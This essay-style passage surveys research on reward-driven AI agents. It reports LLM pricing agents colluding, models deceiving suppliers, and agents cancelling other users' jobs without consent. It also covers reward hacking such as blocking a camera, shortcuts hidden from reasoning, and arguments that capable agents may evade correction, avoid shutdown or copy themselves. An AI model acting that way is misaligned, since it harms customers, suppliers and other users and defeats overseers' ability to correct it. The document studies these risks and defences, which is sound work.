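### Sellers rewarded with profit

Silver and Sutton list profit as a possible reward signal, but a shop's customers have no say in how its owner rates a pricing agent. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested what agents rewarded with profit learn. In each round of a simulated market, two programs each chose one of 15 prices based on both prices from the previous round. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They were not told to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

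The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With two firms, the average gain over 1,000 sessions was 85%. With three firms it was 64%, and with four it was 56%. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 if they all acted as a single monopolist, a gain of 85% means a profit of $185.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the price war cost the first program more than it had gained from the cut. When the programs gave little weight to future rewards, the profit gain fell to 16%. Silver and Sutton want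 agents that plan over long periods, and keeping prices high pays off when agents plan that way.

Those programs needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, which made them an unlikely threat to real shoppers. Language models need far fewer. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit and ran each market for 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level, again without any instruction to collude. The wording of the agents' instructions made a large difference. Agents earned close to monopoly profits when the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and charged less when the instructions reminded them that lower prices sell more.

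Fish and colleagues also reset some markets to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so trying to avoid price wars seems to be part of why the agents' prices are high. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results hold with GPT-5.2. These agents followed instructions and did not train on their profits, so the experiments show what a model can do before any such training. An outer loop that rewarded profit could strengthen the tendency to set high prices.

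### What lowered the prices

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. All rows use the instructions that stress profit.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 |
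| A charge for overpricing | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The charge works much like the one for the treadmill. It multiplies a firm's accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. The agents never learned the formula and saw only that high prices brought in less profit. The figures are rough because the experiment used one model and seven runs per condition. Garra could calculate the competitive price, 1.47, from the simulation's equations, but a regulator would have to estimate it for every product from data that the sellers control.

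Instructions sometimes work better than Garra's warning did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that telling the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Differences between the agents also weakened collusion.

### Agents that run whole businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models more freedom in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location.

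Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations, Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with four for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which every model bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, which saved its customers one cent a bottle. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognized that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway.

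The newest results are better for customers. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Sol also made the most money, turning $500 into an average of $14,428. A company that tested only for collusion would have missed the deception of suppliers.

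Financial trouble may make such behavior more likely. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that agents whose simulated businesses were losing money often chose harmful ways to recover it. These tests show that a bank balance is a poor measure of how a business treats other people. But they all use invented customers and suppliers and tell the agent to make money, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would cheat a real supplier.

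### One agent for each person

Agents can also harm outsiders without cheating anyone, when many of them pursue the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, with one agent per user, to a single coordinator that served everyone. The agents in a team could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent per user | One agent for all |
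|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | Value merged before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In a fourth setting, agents shared a food order or a trip booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

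Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents never did anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the booking task, agents often checked out before reading a message about the request. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing everybody's requests together. None of these agents had trained on its own user's ratings, so the experiment can't show whether such training would make them more selfish.

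GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group's total score can therefore rise even as one member's agent damages another member's work.

Different remedies worked in different settings. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For bookings, putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for trying again. A clinic that lets patients' fitness agents book physiotherapy could impose both kinds of rule, regardless of how each agent is rewarded.

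### Fixed rules and a way to complain

That software guard is a rule the outer loop can't change. The fitness company could have others, such as no treadmill use before seven in a shared building and no canceling other people's appointments. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to markets, with public rules kept outside the agents.

Rules cover only the harms that somebody thought of. A ban on agreeing to fix prices wouldn't have affected Calvano and colleagues' programs, which never made an agreement. A rule can also lead an agent to cause harm in another way. For example, an agent that may not suggest using the treadmill before seven might suggest skipping rope instead.

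A company could discover unexpected harms by letting outsiders complain. The neighbor would need to know that an agent was behind the noise and which company ran it, so the app could give its user a complaint link to pass on. Staff should check complaints before they affect the reward, because a rival company could send thousands of false ones. Complaints work for a neighbor who is woken by the noise every morning, but not for small losses spread over many people. If a pricing agent overcharges a million customers by 25 cents each, probably none of them will complain, even though the total is $250,000.

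### Combining what different people want

A more ambitious solution is to let everyone affected shape the reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the usual version, in which an AI system serving several people should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences. It is difficult to decide how to combine them.

Suppose the user, the partner and a teenager who shares the house vote on when the treadmill runs.

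| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| Partner | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| Teenager | Evening | Morning | Noon |

Two of the three prefer morning to noon, two prefer noon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. An outer loop that kept replacing the current plan with one the majority preferred would never settle on one.

Other voting methods have their own faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three mild conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that the group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's ranking always decides the result.

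Arrow's theorem does not apply to numerical ratings because they also express how strongly people feel. Adding up the ratings in the original treadmill example gives 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, the right answer. But the user can get the opposite result by claiming that the session is worth 10, and nobody can check whether one person's point equals another's. A sum also allows serious harm to one person if enough others gain a little. If 10,000 users each gain 0.01 points from a plan and one neighbor loses 50, the total is still +50.

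The company also has to decide who can give ratings. Including the household is manageable, but including everyone on the street would give people who barely hear the treadmill a say in someone else's exercise. Combined ratings make most sense for a small group that shares something, with fixed rules protecting each member from the others.

### Liability and the law in December 2026

Legal liability could supply the missing penalty for harming people other than the user, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But this works only if the company is likely enough to have to pay. If a court would award the full 8 points but only one victim in four sues successfully, the company's expected cost is 2 points, and an action worth 5 points to it is still profitable.

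US law already covers some of these harms. But Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, so programs that learn to keep prices high without one may escape it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so a company shouldn't expect much leniency because it didn't know what its agent was doing.

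*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, covers three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems, none of which has become law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which comes closest to filling the gap in Silver and Sutton's design. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

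A separate Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text defines a claimant as any person who brings a liability action, not just a user. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws left product liability unaddressed, and that the administration's view of the bill was unclear. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill under which victims of catastrophic harm wouldn't have to prove negligence, but this wouldn't apply to people with smaller harms, such as a tired neighbor or an overcharged customer.

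Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that holding developers liable after harm occurs is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to look for evidence that could be used against it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

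### Whether ordinary rules are enough

Many people would reply that these problems are not unique to AI. Marathon runners wake their partners, and shop owners would charge more if they could. Partners complain, customers go elsewhere, and courts deal with much of the rest. An agent's user and operator could be held responsible for the harm it does under the same rules. Ball (2025) takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute that would reinforce the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as a way to hold AI accountable. It would also set a three-year learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations.

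This is a good answer in the treadmill case. The partner knows whom to blame, the harm is reversible, and a conversation will probably achieve more than a tax on the harm. Rules written too early could also keep agents from people who would benefit from them.

Protection for other people is weaker when one company runs thousands of copies of the same agent. People who compete for a resource usually differ in their habits and guesses, so they spread out. Copies of a model tend to choose alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, which gave the copies a way to choose differently, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. If 10,000 fitness agents all decide that Monday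 at eight is the best time for physiotherapy, patients who book by phone may find no appointments left, even though no single user has done anything wrong.

Speed also matters, because a court case takes years. At one price change a minute, Calvano and colleagues' programs would have needed at least nine months to learn to keep prices high, while the 300 rounds in Fish and colleagues' experiment would take five hours. Limiting agents to one price change a day would stretch those 300 rounds to ten months and give a regulator time to notice. But the limit might backfire, because some economic theory and experiments suggest that sellers coordinate more easily when they commit to a price for longer.

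## Judging whether the design holds for more capable agents

When an agent misbehaves, developers already change the reward and train again, and Silver and Sutton's outer loop partly automates this process. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the process patching in *MONA* and list four assumptions behind it. They are that someone can tell the agent's behavior is bad, that the designers can find a fix that doesn't break the agent, that they can switch the agent off and replace it, and that they can do all this before it causes serious damage.

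These assumptions more or less held when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, because staff noticed the problem within days and had an older model ready. Any of them could fail with a more capable agent. A stronger fitness agent might use plans that no physiotherapist could understand, or run so much of a clinic's scheduling that nobody dared to switch it off.

### Byrnes's case against the design

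Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, published *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* in April 2025, soon after the proposal. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will become very powerful, but he expects their plan to produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

He starts from the claim that an agent could satisfy any of the suggested rewards in a dangerous way. To raise a step count, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise under threat. To raise an exam result, it could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes user feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Today's fitness apps can't do most of this, but the claim is about which actions would earn reward, and it is hard to dispute on that point because a heart-rate sensor, for example,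 doesn't record whether the user is running voluntarily.

Byrnes then argues that choosing among such rewards doesn't help. He pictures an outer loop that adjusts the weights on 100 signals and calls the possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, the loop can't find a safe one. The earlier example of a missing recovery signal also left no good weighting to find, though the harm was much smaller.

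The argument is valid if all the rewards are bad, but that is hard to prove. Silver and Sutton's reward network can also take conversations as input, so it can represent more than weighted sums of sensor readings. Byrnes replies that putting another learning algorithm inside the reward changes how an agent would game it but doesn't prevent the gaming. He invites people to write down a reward so that he can show how it fails. A single safe reward function would refute him, and Silver and Sutton haven't published one.

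Planning creates a further problem, because the agent has to judge a plan before receiving any reward for it. It does this with its value function, which is fitted to past rewards and may be wrong in a new situation. Suppose the fitness agent has learned that booking a medical appointment quickly is worth about 3 points. It considers impersonating the user on the phone to get an earlier slot, which it has never tried. The reward function would subtract 50 points for this, but the value function still estimates +3, so the agent makes the call. The reward of −47 corrects the value function only after the call.

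If the agent keeps learning, it makes this kind of mistake once and then improves. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes says the difference between value and reward therefore matters mainly for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. His example of avoidance is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person decides against it beforehand because of their values. Some people take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. This is sensible for a person, but an agent that protected its current values this way could resist its designer's corrections.

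In the outer loop, developers train an agent, observe it and repair the reward if they dislike what they see. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and to produce impressive, profitable products, but to stop working when an agent with an unwanted goal becomes good enough at planning to foresee the repair. The agent can then plan around the repair, much as someone packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It could hide what it is doing, or copy itself to a computer that the developers don't control.

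Finally, Byrnes argues that kind behavior from such an agent would probably be an act. An agent can learn what people want without wanting the same things, just as a hunter can predict what a deer will do without sharing its goals. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and language models pick up similar tendencies from human text. An agent that learns nearly everything from rewards would have neither the innate drives nor the tendencies learned from text.

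| Premise | Does it depend on a capable agent? | Does it depend on an agent built almost wholly by reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent could satisfy any of the rewards harmfully | No, though only a capable agent could do the worst things | No |
| Choosing among such rewards doesn't help | Yes, because a weak agent can be useful despite a flawed reward | No |
| The value function can differ from the reward in new situations | No, though a capable agent reaches more new situations | Partly, because the agent has to plan with a learned value function |
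| Repair fails once the agent plans around it | Yes | No |
| Kind behavior is probably an act | Yes | Yes |

Building the agent on a language model therefore mainly addresses the last premise. It may also make the agent less likely to want to avoid repair, but it doesn't fix the reward.

### Why long plans make resources useful

An agent can finish the task of helping a user climb four flights of stairs comfortably. If it instead earns more reward for every second cut from the user's climbing time, for as long as it runs, the task never ends. This open-ended optimization can give the agent reasons to seek things its designer never mentioned.

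Suppose that getting access to the user's bank account would lose the fitness agent 5 points now, but would let it buy coaching and equipment that add 0.1 points a day. An agent that plans for a week would lose 4.3 points overall. An agent that plans for five years and counts every day equally would gain 177.5. If the five-year agent discounted rewards by 10% a day, its future gains would be worth only about 1 point, so it would leave the account alone.

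Money is useful for many goals, and so is staying switched on, since an agent that is off usually earns nothing. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that has five years to teach someone Spanish. The agent might copy itself and earn or steal money in case that proves useful.

Alex Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the reward gives all ten states random values from the same distribution, the best policy avoids shutdown for 90% of rewards, because shutdown has the highest value only one time in ten. The theorems cover more general environments that have the right symmetries. When the values that a reward function gives to different states are swapped, the best policy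 keeps more options open for at least half of the resulting reward functions.

These results assume a perfect planner in a small, fully known world, and several assume that the planner cares a great deal about the distant future. They also count possible rewards, but designers don't choose rewards at random and could, for instance, give a large reward for accepting shutdown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that random desires favor keeping options open and preserving those desires, but found no similar bias toward gathering resources. Turner's later essay on reward gives another reason for caution, because training may not produce an agent that maximizes its reward.

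The theorems therefore can't predict what a particular fitness agent will do, but they show that an agent doesn't need a malicious goal to benefit from avoiding shutdown. The practical danger depends on what the agent has access to. An agent limited to three messages a day has few ways to gather resources, while one with email, a payment card and a five-year goal has many.

Testing may not settle whether such an agent is safe. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it an opportunity. The agent might take a real opportunity, or recognize a fake one and behave well until a real one comes. Cohen and his colleagues therefore want governments to stop developers from building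 long-term planners above a certain level of capability.

This dilemma is less severe for weaker agents, which may not recognize a fake opportunity and can't do much with a real one. Testers can also offer small temptations, such as a bank account containing $50. But current models sometimes recognize tests, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the experiments on reward-seeking. Good behavior with $50 is also limited evidence of how an agent would behave if it controlled a company.

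### Replies to the critique

Silver discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025. The host, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimize resting heart rate could lower it to zero. Silver answered that a user could say they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would change its mix of signals. He said the paperclip maker would likewise change course once people showed distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

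Silver's answer works for discomfort that a user can report and a company can act on. It doesn't work for Fry's example, because a user whose heart has stopped can't give feedback. Silver's answer also depends on how the system measures distress. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer distress signals could suppress the signals without relieving the distress. An agent that understood distress perfectly could do this more effectively.

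Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that same month. In public talks, he has questioned whether people need to control AI. In one that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said that the supposedly threatening AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people were projecting the threat onto them. At a 2023 event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he compared AI systems that set their own goals with people, who live together despite wanting different things.

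Silver and Sutton's comparison with people who revise one another's goals relies on a similar view of cooperation. Among people, this works partly because most of them care about others, and partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Byrnes points to Europeans in the Americas, who often made treaties with Native Americans and broke them when it became profitable. This history shows how little protection an agreement gives when one side becomes much stronger and has no other reason to keep it, though one case doesn't show that AI systems would do the same. Silver and Sutton's comparison is more reassuring for an agent whose users can easily replace it.

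Another reply is that companies will have to solve reward hacking just to make useful agents. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that agents aren't very useful if they write impressive papers with false results, or code that passes tests but doesn't work. Developers would then need better rewards before they could build extremely capable agents, and the same methods might make those agents safe.

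Byrnes thinks a developer could make money more easily by withholding the reward until the result is certain, for example, until an agent's profits have been in the bank for months and an audit has found no problem. A capable enough agent would learn to do the work properly, but it would be working for the reward and would have a reason to seize control of it once it could. He also accepts that waiting wouldn't help with work that people can't judge even afterward, such as some research on AI safety.

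The low cheating rates of the best models in late 2026 partly support the commenter. Companies evidently can reduce the cheating that testers detect, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. Those rates don't measure undetected cheating, though, and a customer who never notices a fault has no reason to stop paying. Another commenter suggested that repairs might work in every case developers test and still fail in more extreme ones. The consequences would then depend on how capable the agents are when the repairs fail.

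### What agents inherit from people

An agent built on a language model starts with human habits, and Byrnes accepts that kindness from today's language models is some evidence of how they will behave. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he writes that an AI can accomplish difficult things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome. He expects the search to be ruthless by default, because an algorithm looking for the best way to make a person happy will include drugging them among its options unless something rules that out.

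Byrnes also argues that imitation alone will never take AI far beyond what people know. He therefore expects developers to replace language models rather than modify them to search for outcomes. By late 2026, systems built on language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so modification now looks more likely than he expected. His worry still applies, because further training to achieve outcomes could weaken the human habits that the model started with.

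A commenter on the same essay suggested that language models with added reinforcement learning might pursue outcomes while keeping humanlike goals. The evidence is mixed. A later version of o3, trained with more reinforcement learning, adjusted its honesty more closely to what it believed would score well. But some current models that have also had a lot of reinforcement learning rarely cheat in tests. A reviewer can reasonably count being built on a language model in an agent's favor, but has to test the agent again after each round of training on rewards.

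Sutton may not want this protection. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether models trained by imitation would provide the basis for learning from experience, and his answer began with "No." In Sequoia Capital's interview, he and Khurram Javed say they aim to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Silver's investors also describe an agent that uses no human data. If either company builds such an agent, Byrnes's last premise will apply in full.

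### Rewarding what the agent thinks

In later work, Byrnes looks for a better kind of reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the fitness agent gains 2 points for a false statement and loses 10 if it is caught. Lying then raises its average score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If staff check half of the agent's claims about bookings but only 5% of its claims about the user's progress, a lie about a booking loses 3 points on average, while a lie about progress gains 1.5. Training would therefore teach the agent to lie about progress but not about bookings.

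*Reward Function Design* (2025) defines a reward as "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, as every grounded signal in the fitness example does. It calls for research on rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Human compassion seems to work this way. Someone who has harmed a stranger may feel bad even if nobody will ever find out, because the thought of the stranger's suffering is unpleasant.

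The essay also describes a trade-off between fitting an agent's desires too closely to the reward, in which case the agent will exploit the reward's mistakes, and stopping training early, which may leave the agent with desires that depend on accidents of its early experience. Byrnes suggests that the human brain avoids some of this by learning to recognize other people's feelings when they are present and pausing that learning when they are absent, so people don't gradually learn to stop caring about friends who are out of sight.

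A fitness company could try something similar with a model that detects distress. It could train the model only on sessions where a clinician had examined the user, then freeze it between sessions. The agent's daily conversations couldn't train the detector to treat exhaustion as fine. But the agent could still find messages that the frozen detector misclassifies, so this would limit only one kind of drift.

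A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed treating reward as imperfect evidence of what is valuable. An agent that treated reward this way would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence might show it was wrong. These are all hypotheses, and Byrnes says he doesn't have a full answer. He bases much of his account of the brain on theory that still needs experimental testing. Rewarding thoughts would also require a reliable way to read them, and training can make an agent's thoughts harder to read.

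### A correction that hid the fault

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

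Counting only openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty seem much more effective than it was. This was one accidental run, not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Rewarding reasoning that left out the shortcut would have been enough to produce the result. That is worrying for an outer loop, which could make a fault harder to find without any planning by the agent.

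For example, suppose staff at the fitness company notice that the agent's reasoning often includes plans to make users feel guilty. They penalize such plans, and the plans disappear from the reasoning. The agent might have changed its messages too, or it might be sending the same messages with a different explanation. Staff can find out only by judging the messages separately from the reasoning, preferably with reviewers whose verdicts are never used in the reward.

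Byrnes predicted something similar in a footnote. He expected early warning signs, such as an AI trying and failing to conceal dangerous behavior, and he expected developers to train those signs away, congratulate themselves and continue to build stronger agents.

### Shortening the horizon

*MONA* describes a training method that doesn't rely on detecting the fault. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

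reward now + expected later rewards

while an agent trained with MONA learns to maximize

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can therefore still take actions with distant benefits, but only when the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose the fitness agent can ask its user to keep wearing the watch or to record walks by hand. If the user records them by hand, the agent can encourage generous estimates the following week.

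| Choice | Reward this week | Reward next week | Physiotherapist's approval | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the watch | 5 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Record by hand | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Ordinary training favors recording by hand, but MONA favors the watch because the physiotherapist sees no health benefit in giving it up. This holds even if the physiotherapist doesn't suspect a trick.

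Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings, two of them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model long out of date by late 2026. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

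In another, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that very little income was left over. The MONA version did about as well as possible without using nationality.

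This was probably not another case of a penalty teaching a model to hide a fault, even though a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it in the tone. The model may have tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

The third setting was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but the MONA agent pushed in only one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original data for a neural network version, agents cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

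Heath then replaced the original's perfect approval with a learned model's judgment, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. It had only 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million, so more training might help. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, since an agent that rarely does anything may not have learned how to cheat.

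### What the shorter horizon gives up

MONA conflicts with the central idea of grounded rewards. The reward for the current step can still come from measurements, but approval must not depend on the later effects of the agent's action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its summaries, and the cheating returned. For anything beyond the current step, a safe version therefore has to rely on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement.

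MONA also conflicts with waiting for later ratings, which can expose a plan that the agent oversold. A rating given after eight weeks depends on outcomes, so it can reward a trick that takes eight weeks to work. Farquhar and colleagues would rather rate actions using foresight and deal with flattery and other one-step tricks separately. MONA doesn't prevent those tricks, because a flattering message can earn its reward immediately. A company could use the later ratings to audit the agent while keeping them out of its training.

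The greater drawback is that the agent won't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer can't recognize. AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert players, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. If an odd pattern of sprints and rest would lower users' heart rates more than any known program, an ordinary agent might discover it, but a MONA agent would need a physiotherapist who could see why it might work. Byrnes considers the method too limiting and thinks that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals.

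Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for agents whose reward hacking people can't detect, or for uses where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could probably still detect and repair reward hacking. They proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control its later rewards, but the agent could still find a harmful strategy by chance or retain one from earlier training.

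A designer can also choose an intermediate horizon. In the grid, agents with poor approval needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but cheating appeared when it was too long. A fitness company could start with one day, then try a week and a month, checking the stair climb and reading messages at each stage. It should stop well before the horizon at which cheating begins, because a stronger model might find the same trick with less planning.

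### When to refuse a stronger agent

Suppose the company wants to put a more capable model into the same design. A reviewer should refuse after any of these observations:

- Complaints about a fault fall after a correction, but a check that has never been part of training finds the fault just as often.
- The agent behaves better when it can tell that it is in a test. If it admits 98% of failed bookings in obvious tests and 80% in disguised ones, the company can't rely on the higher figure.
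- It tries to avoid shutdown, copy itself, alter its records or get access that its task doesn't require. One confirmed attempt is enough, because training against visible attempts may leave the hidden ones.
- Its reward rises with each stronger version while the stair climb stays the same or gets worse.
- Experts can't explain why its best plans work, and a mistake in those plans could do permanent harm.
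- Staff can't stop it and restore an older version before it could do that harm. They should find this out in a drill, with the agent handling its normal workload.

An agent that passes may still be unsafe, because an agent that could recognize every test might show none of the first three warning signs. The reviewer must therefore also assess what the agent could do if it worked against the company. If it could defeat the monitoring or prevent its own replacement, good test results aren't enough to approve it. The company can keep the older agent, or it can limit the new one to a one-day horizon, require a clinician to approve each new exercise plan, and block access to email and payments.
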